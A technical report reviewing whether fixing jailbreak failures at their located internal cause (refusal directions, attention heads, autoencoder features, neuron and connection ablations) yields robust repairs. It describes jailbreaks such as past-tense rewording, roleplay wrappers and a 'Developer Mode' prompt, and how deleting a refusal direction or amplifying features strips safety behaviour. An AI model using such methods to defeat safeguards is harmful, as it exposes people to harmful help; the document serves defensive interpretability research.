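# Whether repairing a safety failure at its located internal cause gives a robust fix

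## Located failures, repairs and what counts as robust

Large language models are neural networks that generate text. Developers turn them into chat models by training them further on example conversations. This includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Developers commonly respond by training the model on the jailbreaks that worked. Some researchers instead look inside the model for the part, or the pattern of activity, that produces the failure, and change the model there. Most of the founding experiments on this approach date from 2023 and 2024 and used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Researchers still disagree about whether these changes remove a failure or only move it to other inputs and other parts of the network.

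### A request refused, then answered

A chat model that refuses a harmful request may answer it once the user rewords it. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) put harmful requests in the past tense, as if asking about history. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, but 88% when 20 rewordings were allowed per request. Fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested that adding past-tense examples to the training data could close this particular gap, but this approach requires someone to anticipate each gap.

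To see what an internal remedy would look like, one needs a rough picture of the inside. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, passes each token through a stack of layers. At any layer the token has an activation, a long vector of numbers. A layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

x_next = x + (attention output) + (MLP output)

Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream.

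Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space of vectors. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one for refusal. They averaged activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a vector r. To delete the direction, they removed from every activation x the part that lies along it:

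x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. In 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, the deletion sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions. Adding r had the opposite effect: models began to refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, traced the refused-then-answered case inside four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They left the harmful request in plain sight and put a roleplay wrapper around it: a persona, a scenario and some instructions. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the models had refused between 41.0 and 99.4% of the plain requests. Averaged over four wrappers, the range under roleplay was 0 to 10.4%. (In three of the four models the wrapped prompts also lacked a system message that the plain ones had, so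 roleplay may not account for the whole drop.)

They then measured how far activations for harmful requests differ from activations for matched harmless ones, where a score of 1 means the difference is as strong as in the plain prompt. Over the request's own words, the score stayed at 0.75 to 0.80 in the later layers, even when the wrapper had turned a refusal into an answer. At the few tokens that open the model's reply, the score fell to 0.09 to 0.14 in those cases, and to 0.26 to 0.30 when the model still refused despite the wrapper. So the activations still separate harmful from harmless requests while the model reads the request, but much of that separation has faded by the time the reply begins.

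This suggests a repair that adds the missing difference back at the start of the reply. A repair here means any change to weights or activations that aims to stop a located failure. With this repair, in selected settings, the models again refused 100% of the requests that the wrapper had got them to answer.

### Located, stopped, gone

Describing that result as "found and fixed" combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that researchers have located a cause, in the sense that changing this part of the model changes the behaviour. The second is that a particular change there stops the failure they observed. The third is that the failure is gone.

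The roleplay study gives good evidence of a cause, because the researchers kept the prompts the same, changed only the activations, and saw the behaviour change. They claim only causal influence in the settings they tested, and say they have neither a complete account of roleplay jailbreaks nor a uniquely identified circuit.

The 100% is weaker evidence that the repair stops the observed failure than it looks, because Chowdhury and colleagues built the repair from the same requests on which they measured it. They treat that step as exploratory. Better evidence comes from a test in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on requests they had kept out of the selection. They replaced the outputs of three attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention module) in one layer with outputs recorded when the prompt had no roleplay scenario, and harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points. The reverse swap,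 which put the scenario's head outputs into a prompt without the scenario, raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points. These heads look like a good place to block the jailbreak, but they are probably only part of the reason it works.

The researchers do not claim to have eliminated the failure. They ran the main edits on wrappers they had written themselves, and a user can always write another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn more generally that the results of such experiments depend on the prompts used and do not support claims about the model's behaviour on other prompts. They also distinguish activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour from those that are necessary for it. An experiment can establish sufficiency without necessity, or the reverse.

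### Four tests, and the price

A repair is robust if the failure does not return when conditions change. The conditions that matter most are the input, the attacker's knowledge, the computation's path through the network, and the weights.

The mildest change is a new input, which can be a paraphrase of the request that prompted the repair or a type of attack that wasn't used to make it. For example, a repair built from roleplay prompts should also be tested on past-tense rewordings, translations and machine-optimised strings of text.

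An attack by someone who knows about the repair is harder to withstand than one that is merely new. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence being tested, by an attacker who may have access to the model's weights or may only be able to send prompts. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) noted that they had tested one of their defences, a detector that reads activations and halts harmful replies, only against attackers who did not know about it and did not optimise against it.

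A repair can also fail because other pathways inside the model produce the same behaviour. If two components can each produce it alone, which Heimersheim and Nanda call an OR gate, then after one is deleted the other still produces it. Networks also contain backup components that take over only when something disrupts the usual ones, an effect known as compensation. Researchers have to look inside the repaired model for other parts that produce the behaviour, because a drop in harmful answers on a fixed set of prompts doesn't rule them out.

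The last test is further training. If a removed behaviour comes back after a handful of examples (relearning), the repair probably hid the behaviour and left its underlying mechanism intact. Almost any model can learn almost anything with enough training, so relearning speed should be compared with how quickly a model that never had the behaviour learns it. The test matters most for models with public weights, which anyone can fine-tune, but developers also keep training their own models after a repair.

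The usual measure in tests that use attacks is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was set up. When Arditi and colleagues deleted the refusal direction from the weights of Llama-2 7B, they got harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with the developer's default system prompt and to 79.9% without it. The rate also depends on the number of attempts, as the 20 past-tense rewordings illustrate, and on the grader. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, checked their automatic grader by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful may have been false positives.

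A model that refuses everything would pass all of these tests, so researchers should also report a repair's side effects. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, define removing a behaviour as making an edit that is effective, so that the model does badly at the unwanted behaviour, and specific, so that it does as well as before at everything distinct from it. In safety work, the side effects are lost capability and over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. One of the roleplay edits tested by Chowdhury and colleagues raised refusals of the matched harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and by 87.4 in Gemma, which means Gemma refused nearly all of them.

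General tests can miss the side effects of a repair. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) found that after some repairs, a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, hardly changed, but the model refused many more harmless requests that resembled the one the repair targeted.

### One shared cause, or one route among several

Behind the disagreement over these repairs are two pictures of what sits at the located spot.

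According to the shared-cause hypothesis, many inputs lead to harmful output through the same internal state. Zou and colleagues state that the representation a model uses to generate a harmful output does not depend on the attack that elicited it, so a defence that acts on the representation is "attack-agnostic". Such a defence is attractive because developers can describe the kinds of answer that should never appear, even though they cannot list every prompt that might elicit one. The finding that a single direction controls refusal in 13 models makes it plausible that, for some behaviours, many inputs do act through a single internal state.

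The rival hypothesis is that a repair suppresses one route to the failure and leaves others open. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning suppresses unwanted capabilities more than it removes them, including a comparison of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities. They designed their own method to reach the abilities beneath the wrapper. If this view is right, a repair made by fine-tuning may also leave the underlying abilities intact, whichever part of the network it targets.

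Work on why jailbreaks succeed also lends this side some support. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports that different jailbreak methods rely on distinct, non-linear features, though it acknowledges that there may be universal features its probes could not detect. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, explain jailbreaks one prompt at a time. They copy small pieces of the activations from the original, refused prompt into the run on the successful jailbreak until the model refuses again. In a Llama chat model this took six pieces on average, whereas earlier methods generally failed even after 20. They argue that different jailbreaks may strengthen or suppress different concepts, and that a single explanation for all of them would miss this. However, the small sets of pieces found for different prompts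 could still overlap considerably.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and related behaviour, from declining to help with crimes to declining questions that lack necessary information. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them to the activations had nearly the same effect, increasing refusal of both harmful and harmless requests. Deleting the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50% in categories unrelated to safety. By contrast, deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal broadly. Refusal in these models seems to have several parts that one well-chosen edit can still affect.

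Some of the dispute also comes from people meaning different causes. A defender can strengthen a bottleneck for *refusal*, but an attacker with the weights can delete it. The argument for repairing a shared cause depends on there being a bottleneck for producing *harmful answers*, and evidence for one kind of bottleneck is not evidence for the other.

The hypotheses make different predictions. If the cause is shared, a repair should work about as well on attack types that its makers never used as on those they did. An adaptive attacker would have to get a harmful answer without going through the altered part, and inputs that do this should be rare or yield garbled text. No substitute pathway should carry the behaviour inside the repaired model. If the repair blocks only one route, its effect should fade as attacks become less like the training examples, a moderately patient search should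 find inputs that get around it, and a substitute pathway should carry the behaviour.

Of these tests, further training is the least able to distinguish the two views. If the repair blocked only one of several routes to the failure, the model should relearn the failure quickly, because the capability was there all along. But a repair at a true bottleneck could be undone just as quickly, because there is only one thing to undo. A repair that passed the other tests and failed this one would show that the capability had survived in the weights, but not that the failure had many routes. Which view is right may also depend on the kind of failure.

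### Two names with two meanings

"Patching" is the worse of the two. For Heimersheim and Nanda, activation patching is a diagnostic that leaves the model itself unchanged. Researchers copy some of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another and see how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the term in the same way. Its example copies activations from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum to see whether the model's answer shifts from Rome to Paris.

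Canesse and colleagues use the same term for a repair, by which they mean an intervention that suppresses an unsafe behaviour whenever the model runs. The four methods they test under this name are all forms of activation steering, which adds or rescales vectors inside the model. The paper they cite for the term, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), is about locating components.

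In 2023, Li and colleagues used "circuit breaking" to mean cutting a few connections between a model's components. A year later, Zou and colleagues used "circuit breakers" for fine-tuning that pushes the activations behind harmful outputs away from their original direction, and cited the 2023 work as an approach that had proved insufficient. In this report, "targeted ablation" means the cutting, "representation rerouting" means the fine-tuning, and "circuit breaker" means only a model that has gone through rerouting.

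## Finding the cause, and whether its location says where to repair

To locate a failure, researchers usually start with two runs of the model that behave differently but are otherwise nearly the same. For a jailbreak, one run gets the harmful request in its plain form, which the model refuses, and the other gets a reworded version, which the model answers. The runs diverge somewhere between the prompt and the first words of the reply, and researchers try to find where. Whether that is also a good place to repair the failure is a separate question.

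### Copying activations from the refused run

To use activation patching on a jailbreak, the researcher copies the activation at one layer and one token from a run where the model refused into the jailbreak run. If the model now refuses, the copied activation was enough to restore refusal in that run. Repeating the swap across layers and tokens shows where it restores refusal.

Copying the other way, from the jailbreak run into the refused run, tests whether a change at that spot is enough to break refusal. The two tests can give different results. In the roleplay study, copying at the attention heads was much better at blocking the jailbreak than at recreating it.

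Neither swap shows what the copied vector contained. An activation carries the topic, tone and grammar of a prompt along with anything related to safety, and the swap moves all of it at once. To narrow this down, researchers can copy only the part that lies along a chosen direction v (of length one) and leave the rest of the jailbreak's activation h_j as it was:

h_new = h_j − (v · h_j) v + (v · h_o) v

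where h_o is the activation from the original, refused prompt. This can show that a particular direction matters, but someone has to supply the direction.

### Directions from averages, features from autoencoders

One way to find a direction is to take the difference of means, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. Averaging over many prompts cancels what varies from one request to the next, and the subtraction leaves whatever differs consistently between the harmful and harmless sets. If the harmful prompts happen to be shorter, or are more often commands, the direction will partly encode length or phrasing. It may also mix harmfulness with refusal. Kumar and Ahuja cite evidence that models represent the two separately, but comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones cannot separate them, because the two sets differ in both.

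The subtraction alone therefore shows only a correlation. The causal evidence is that deleting the direction and adding it changed refusal in opposite ways. This shows that the direction can be used to control refusal, but a given jailbreak may still work by some other means. Because Arditi and colleagues added the direction at every token of the prompt, their result gives little indication of which part of a prompt was responsible.

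A sparse autoencoder supplies directions without anyone choosing a concept first. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. It converts an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = φ(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here φ is a non-linear function, and training adjusts the weights W and offsets b so that x̂ is close to x while f stays sparse. W_d stores each feature's direction in activation space. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly. For example, one feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates strongly on the marker that opens the model's reply when the user has just asked for something violent, sexual or illegal.

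A strongly active feature shows that the activation has a component in that feature's direction. Only an intervention can show whether that component affects the output. The feature's label is an interpretation of examples and can be wrong. Coverage is also a problem, because an autoencoder learns only from the text its makers ran through the model. Kumar and Ahuja found Llama's features much easier to interpret than Gemma-2's, and attributed this to the Llama autoencoder having been trained on chat data.

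### The fewest changes that bring back a refusal

Kumar and Ahuja combined these features with activation patching in LOCA, the method behind their prompt-by-prompt explanations of jailbreaks. It takes one successful jailbreak and the plain request it came from, and searches as follows:

1. It repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until every token of the jailbreak has a counterpart to copy from.
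2. It measures the gap between the two runs as the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between their predictions for the first token of the reply.
3. For every token and every feature direction v, it estimates how much copying that single component would change the gap.
4. It makes the most promising copy, recalculates all the estimates, and repeats up to 20 times.

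The estimate in the third step is a product:

estimated change = (∇KL · v) × ((h_o − h_j) · v)

The first factor is how sensitive the gap is to movement along v, and the second is how far the copy would move the activation.

The researchers started with 10,800 jailbreak prompts made with 35 methods and kept the pairs in which a model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. Llama's test set had 225 such pairs. Restoring refusal took 6 to 8 changes in Llama's early layers, about 9 in Gemma-3-27B, 10 in Qwen3-8B and 12 in Gemma-2-2B. The search succeeded only in later layers for two of these models, from around layer 36 in Gemma-3-27B and layer 22 in Qwen3-8B. The older methods averaged their estimates over all tokens and chose every change at once. LOCA did worse on every measure when the researchers put those two simplifications back into it.

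The location of the cause varied with the layer examined. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly selected tokens inside the user's request. By the middle layers, it had shifted towards punctuation and the fixed tokens that the chat format places after the request. Presumably the same information passes through both places on its way to the reply, so the jailbreak has no single location.

One case shows the limits of interpreting these changes. The jailbreak told Llama that it was running in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asked for help acquiring firearms illegally. At layer 11, two changes were enough to make Llama refuse. LOCA strengthened the feature that responds to harmful requests and weakened one that responds to requests for code, which suggests that the attack had made the request resemble a harmless programming task. But at layer 3, refusal took five changes, and the last strengthened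 a feature that the researchers had labelled as a sign of harmless questions. They think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

The weakest part of the method is its reliance on the first token. In 10% of the eligible Llama pairs, the refusal and the jailbroken answer began with the same word, which gives LOCA almost no signal to use. One jailbreak got the model to open with a standard refusal and then answer anyway. To check whether the first token was a good proxy for the whole reply, the researchers graded full replies for 50 Llama cases, and LOCA again did better than the other methods.

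They also found that pairing the tokens at random worked as well as pairing them in order. They had not expected this, and suspect that most tokens of the plain request carry the same safety information. For a repair, this means the exact source of the copied information hardly matters. Where the information is copied to seems to matter, since 20 changes chosen by the older methods usually failed.

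LOCA shows that a handful of changes is enough to restore refusal on one prompt. Because the search is greedy, a smaller set or a quite different one might work just as well. The same changes would need to recur across many jailbreaks to justify basing a permanent repair on them.

### From a word in the prompt to a weakness in the model

Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, looked for features that make answers more harmful when amplified, whereas LOCA looks for changes that restore refusal. For each of 265 unsafe prompts, covering 14 categories of harm, they had another language model pick out the harmful words and phrases in an unsafe response. A second tool turned each phrase into a direction in activation space. They then found the prompt token whose activation lined up best with one of those directions, and the autoencoder features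 that were strongest on that token in each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. Finally, they grouped these features with others that tend to be active alongside them and amplified the top three in a group while the model answered.

A judge model scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Of 10,306 amplified answers, 17.4% scored higher than the model's ordinary answer to the same prompt. When the ordinary answer scored 1, 4.8% of amplified answers scored 4 or 5. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 25. Das and colleagues consider their main result to be that starting from the single best-aligned token worked about as well as starting from every aligned token in the prompt.

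The model has learned to activate certain features when a harmful word appears, and amplifying those features can change its answer from harmless to harmful. A defender can therefore use harmful words, which are easy to list, to find a small number of places inside the model to inspect, though anyone else with access to the weights could do the same.

It is less certain that these are the right places. The researchers also amplified the features on harmless rewrites of the prompts, where only 6.0% of answers became more harmful, and concluded that the features are largely specific to harmful prompts. But the study doesn't show that the choice of features matters, because it never amplifies other features equally strongly on the same requests.

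The omission matters because some of the features have odd labels. In one financial-crime example, the effective group consisted of features for weather forecasts, graphics code and mathematical scales. Das and colleagues see a link to the harm category in most of the features they inspected. Alternatively, a hard enough push in many directions may disturb the model's behaviour and make some of its answers harmful.

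The finding also may not extend to chat models. The Gemma-2-2B model tested appears to be the pretrained version, which lacks the refusal training that a repair would normally protect. Amplification had little effect on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, though the researchers used features from the pretrained 9B model at only three layers. The method seems useful for generating candidates, each of which then needs its own causal test.

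### Why the place that holds the information may be the wrong place to edit

Even when the cause is located correctly, whether to make the repair there is a separate question. Researchers often treat a successful edit at a located spot as confirmation that they found the right one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work better where localisation finds the information.

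Hase and colleagues studied facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. This method scrambles the words "The Space Needle" with random noise, which cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to almost nothing. It then copies in activations from the unscrambled run, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measures how much of that probability returns. Their main editing method, ROME, overwrites a fact by changing the weights of a single MLP layer. For each of 652 facts, they compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of an edit there.

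At layer 6, where ROME normally operates, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of this looks like a ceiling effect, because ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variance for tracing to explain. But the researchers also ran four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2%. Tracing was most clearly informative in a task they designed to imitate it, with the same noise in the input.

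The residual stream may explain this. Several layers can each add a little to it in favour of "Seattle", and Hase and colleagues hypothesise that an edit at another layer can outweigh them all. Tracing finds where the information is during the computation, but an editor needs to know where a change will affect the output, which depends on what later layers do with it. Hase and colleagues also point out that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so one would expect where information enters to matter more than it did.

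This result may not apply directly to safety. The prompts were short English sentences with one correct completion, and an edit had to change the answer to only one question, whereas a safety repair has to change how a model responds to a vast range of requests. The experiments also compared whole MLP layers, while most work on refusal uses directions. The results held up on paraphrases, but the researchers did not test the edits against attackers, so two layers that look equally good in their data could differ a lot under attack. The task in the study most like a safety repair is erasure, which resembles unlearning (removing hazardous knowledge from a model), and tracing was no more useful there.

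Later work outside factual recall supports the same conclusion. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) found that five models all settled the plus or minus sign in a mathematical answer late, at identifiable layers and along a single direction. Yet the same intervention at those layers had success rates ranging from 4% to 93% across the models. Some models had redundant components that wrote the same sign, or later layers that restored it, a form of compensation.

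*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) offers a practical alternative to relying on localisation, which is to test a weak version of the intervention first. In experiments on three models, the response to weak activation steering was by far the best predictor of the response to stronger steering. Localisation added little to the predictions.

Locating the cause can still reduce the number of parameters that need training. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes training language-model agents on corrections of their own mistakes. In a Qwen model, training only the located layers changed 3.3 million parameters, compared with 15 million for ordinary fine-tuning. The agent's remaining "burden" score was slightly worse (0.225 compared with 0.205, where lower is better), but it kept more of the behaviour that had been fine before. Experiments on five model families produced no general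 rule for when restricting the training in this way helps.

### Three unsafe models and one repair

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) provides a more direct test for safety. It compares three unsafe versions each of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, made by fine-tuning on harmful answers, by reinforcement learning, and by deleting the refusal direction. On direct harmful requests, all six scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmfulness, so they were hard to tell apart.

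The repair was the same for each. The researchers computed the refusal direction v in the original, safe model. For every harmful prompt, they measured how far the safe model's activation extended along v (α_safe) and how far the unsafe model's did (α_unsafe), and then moved the unsafe activation h to close the difference:

h_new = h + λ(α_safe − α_unsafe) v

With λ = 1, this is the single-direction swap described earlier, except that the copied component comes from another model instead of another prompt. Larger values overshoot that component. They tried a range of layers and values of λ on held-out harmful prompts and reported the best result for each model.

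In both model families, the repair strongly restored refusal in the model that had lost the direction, partly restored it in the reinforcement-learning model, and had essentially no effect on it in the fine-tuned model. The reported result is the best across all the settings tried, so a poor choice of layer or strength is unlikely to explain the failure on the fine-tuned model.

The success is the least surprising of the three results, because the repair restores what the deletion removed. The reinforcement-learning model had kept much more of the normal difference between harmful and harmless prompts along v than the fine-tuned model had. It also rated harmful requests as policy violations about as reliably as the original model did, but then answered them. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the safety signal is largely intact but no longer drives behaviour in the same way. If so, a repair that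 strengthens the signal can have only a limited effect, because the change lies in how the rest of the network uses it.

The damage in the fine-tuned model was widespread. Its activations had drifted furthest from the original model's. The fine-tuned Llama model's score on an easy science exam fell from 73.9 to 42.4, while the Llama model without the refusal direction scored 74.2. A repair along several directions might have done better, since the experiment restored only one.

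The models also responded differently to a prompt that asked them to reflect on safety before answering. In Qwen, the prompt cut the reinforcement-learning model's harmfulness score from 5.00 to 1.00, but the fine-tuned model's score only from 4.8 to 4.1. The Llama results are less clear, because two versions of the paper give very different scores for the fine-tuned model after reflection (2.5 and 4.78).

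Measuring only harmful answers would have given no reason to expect the same repair to work on one of these models and fail on another. The refusal direction was a well-established location in the safe model, but the researchers could learn little from it about what had gone wrong in a model that later training had changed until they measured that model too.

### What to record before intervening

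Before changing anything, a repairer should record how concentrated the cause is, using a curve that shows how much of the behaviour each additional change restores. This is more informative than a single count, such as six changes. A steep curve means that a small repair could work, while a flat one suggests damage like that in the fine-tuned models, where restoring one direction achieved nothing. The repairer should also record the layer, because the same "Developer Mode" jailbreak took two changes at layer 11 and five at layer 3.

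The record should also state how many inputs the location was tested on and how the researchers chose them. LOCA's 225 Llama pairs are a sizeable set, but they contain only jailbreaks that had worked on that model, so the more successful attack methods make up more of the set. A location found on such a sample may generalize poorly to rarer attacks. Researchers can check for this by keeping some prompts, and preferably some whole types of attack, out of the search and testing the location on those.

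Finally, a study should include a random-location control, which applies the same intervention at the same strength in randomly chosen places. If random places work nearly as well, the search has not found anything specific, even if the effect at the chosen location is large. Kabir and Tiganj planned such a control by pairing their repair with random directions. The random pairing in LOCA tests something else, because it varies the source of the copied information while the search still determines the destination. For the word-based features in Gemma, a random-location control would help show whether a feature for weather forecasts has anything to do with financial crime.

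## Removing the located part, and how the rest of the network compensates

The most direct repair, targeted ablation, is to delete only the part of the model that researchers have located. It needs few examples and no retraining of the model's weights. It also tests whether they located the right part, because deleting the cause of the failure should stop the failure. But both the repair and the test assume that the rest of the network works as it did before the deletion, when it often works differently.

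### What to delete and what to leave in its place

An ablation can remove a whole layer, an attention head, a neuron (one unit inside an MLP), a feature such as one that ties a profession to a gender, a direction, or a single connection between two components. Removing a smaller target usually disrupts less of the network's other behavior, but there are more candidates to search through. If a head has several functions, deleting it removes all of them, while cutting one of its connections only stops its output from reaching one later component.

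Researchers delete a direction r from an activation h with the projection that Arditi and colleagues applied to refusal, h′ = h − (r · h) r, where r has length one. If h = (3, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product r · h is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, so the part of h along r is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting it leaves h′ = (1.44, −1.08). The dot product of r and h′ is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so nothing along r remains. If the model encodes another concept along the first axis, the deletion also lowers the reading for that concept from 3 to 1.44, because the two directions overlap.

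Whichever part researchers remove, later layers still need a value in its place. Zero ablation uses zero, which is simple, but the part's output may never be zero in normal use, and Li and colleagues warn that such an unusual value can itself act as a strong signal to later components. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over many texts, which is the best guess when the actual value is unavailable. Resample ablation copies the value from a run on another prompt. This value is realistic, but results vary with the prompt, so researchers average over several.

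The projection is a zero ablation along r. A mean ablation would also add back the average component along r on ordinary prompts. If that average is 1, the result is (1.44, −1.08) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, −0.28).

### Twelve cuts in GPT-2

In their 2023 work, Li and colleagues put their two requirements for removing a behaviour, that the edit be effective and specific, into formal terms. They treat a behaviour as a distribution D of texts on which the model M has a loss L below some threshold K. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so it is low when the model gives the actual next words a high probability.) An edited model M* no longer has the behaviour if

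L(M*, D) > K

and if, for every behaviour D′ that has no overlap with D,

L(M*, D′) ≤ L(M, D′)

This is a demanding standard, because a model can stop writing the unwanted text and still be good at predicting it.

Their test case was toxic text from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. They represented the network as a graph of 158 nodes: the input, the output, and every attention head and MLP. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could remove one component's output from the input to one later component. This cuts one of the graph's 11,611 connections.

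No one could try every combination of cuts, so the researchers learned which ones to make. They gave each connection a weight w between 0 and 1, and the component at the receiving end read

w · v + (1 − w) · μ

where v is the real output and μ is its replacement, either zero or the mean. All weights started at 1, which leaves the model intact. Training then adjusted the weights to minimise

L(ordinary text) − α · L(toxic text) + λ · (penalty for cuts)

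The first term protects normal performance, while the second rewards the model for predicting toxic text badly. The researchers increased the penalty λ during training, so the search first found cuts that worked and then dropped the unnecessary ones. At the end, they rounded every weight to 0 or 1. The ordinary text was 10,000 samples from the web, and the toxic text came from forum comments that a classifier had scored above 0.9 for toxicity.

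The search cut 12 connections, about 0.1% of the total, when the replacement was zero, and 84 when it was the mean. The researchers compared both versions with fine-tuning towards the same goal and with task arithmetic, which fine-tunes a copy of the model to be more toxic and then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.

| Model | Toxicity of completions | Toxicity on the worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
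|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 cuts | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 cuts | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

The 12 cuts had almost no side effects, but they reduced the toxicity of completions by only about a quarter. They barely changed the loss on toxic text, and with 84 cuts that loss fell slightly. On toxic passages that the original model had predicted well, with a loss under 5, the 12 cuts raised the average loss from 4.435 to 4.486. If K is 5, the edited model still has the behaviour by the researchers' own definition.

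Fine-tuning, by contrast, nearly eliminated toxic completions and made the model very bad at predicting toxic text, but it also made the model much worse at continuing ordinary text after a toxic passage. Li and colleagues had expected fine-tuning to carry risks of this kind because it can adjust millions of parameters to fit a small set of bad examples, while a cut can only remove information. Their own figures show that task arithmetic raised the loss on toxic text more than the 12 cuts did, although they write that the cuts beat it on every measure.

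The same method came much closer to the definition in a tiny network that classifies handwritten digits. Cutting 400 of its roughly 38,000 connections reduced its accuracy on unseen 3s from near-perfect to 21%, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

A year later, in one sentence of their review of earlier work, Zou and colleagues dismissed this bottom-up approach as insufficient. Their main experiments compare representation rerouting with refusal training and adversarial training, not with ablation. The GPT-2 figures support their verdict on that experiment, but they are much weaker evidence about chat models, since GPT-2 Small had no refusal training and the cuts came from a single search.

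### Refusals that changed only their wording

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, ablated single neurons in newer chat models. They reduced the choice between refusing and complying to one number F. This is the average logit of typical refusal openings, such as "Sorry", minus the average logit of typical compliant ones, such as "Sure". (A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities.) They then gave every neuron n an importance

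I_n = c_n · Δa_n

where c_n is how strongly the neuron's output pushes F up or down, which one can calculate from the weights. Δa_n is how much its activation changes when the harmful keyword in a prompt is slightly garbled. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the keyword and also affects the opening of the reply.

The researchers selected the top 50 of Qwen3-4B's 350,208 neurons, and all 50 were in the last fifth of the network. Zeroing their output cut F by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 56.6% on 200 other harmful prompts. Zeroing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed F by 0.2%. Copying the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into six harmless ones made the model refuse all six, so by the usual causal tests these are refusal neurons.

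But when Liu and colleagues read the replies to 520 harmful requests, they found that the ablated model still withheld help. The form of the reply changed in 80% of cases, most often from a stock refusal to a warning that the activity was illegal and harmful. The researchers classed only three replies as compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. They conclude that the neurons control which kind of refusal the model gives, not whether it refuses. That conclusion may be a little too strong, because another 96 replies went from refusal to an "unclear" category, and some of those began as an article or story on the requested subject.

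The change in wording could be mistaken for a change in mechanism because every measurement up to that point depended on how the reply began. The researchers had both chosen and confirmed the neurons by their effect on the opening. In intact models the opening is a good guide, and the sign of F matched the actual reply on 94 to 100% of harmful prompts. But this works only because stock openings and refusals normally go together. The ablation separated them, so a proxy checked on the original model needs to be checked again on the repaired one.

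The same paper shows how easily this can mislead. The intact model had refused 14 of the 16 original prompts, and the researchers report that 12 of those 14 "flipped" to compliance after the ablation, based on the first 60 tokens of each reply. That is hard to reconcile with 3 cases of compliance in 520. Perhaps the shorter test counted any reply without the stock refusal as compliance. The opposite error is also possible. A repair that makes a model open with an apology more often will look like a success even if the model then answers, as Llama did in one of the jailbreaks that Kumar and Ahuja studied.

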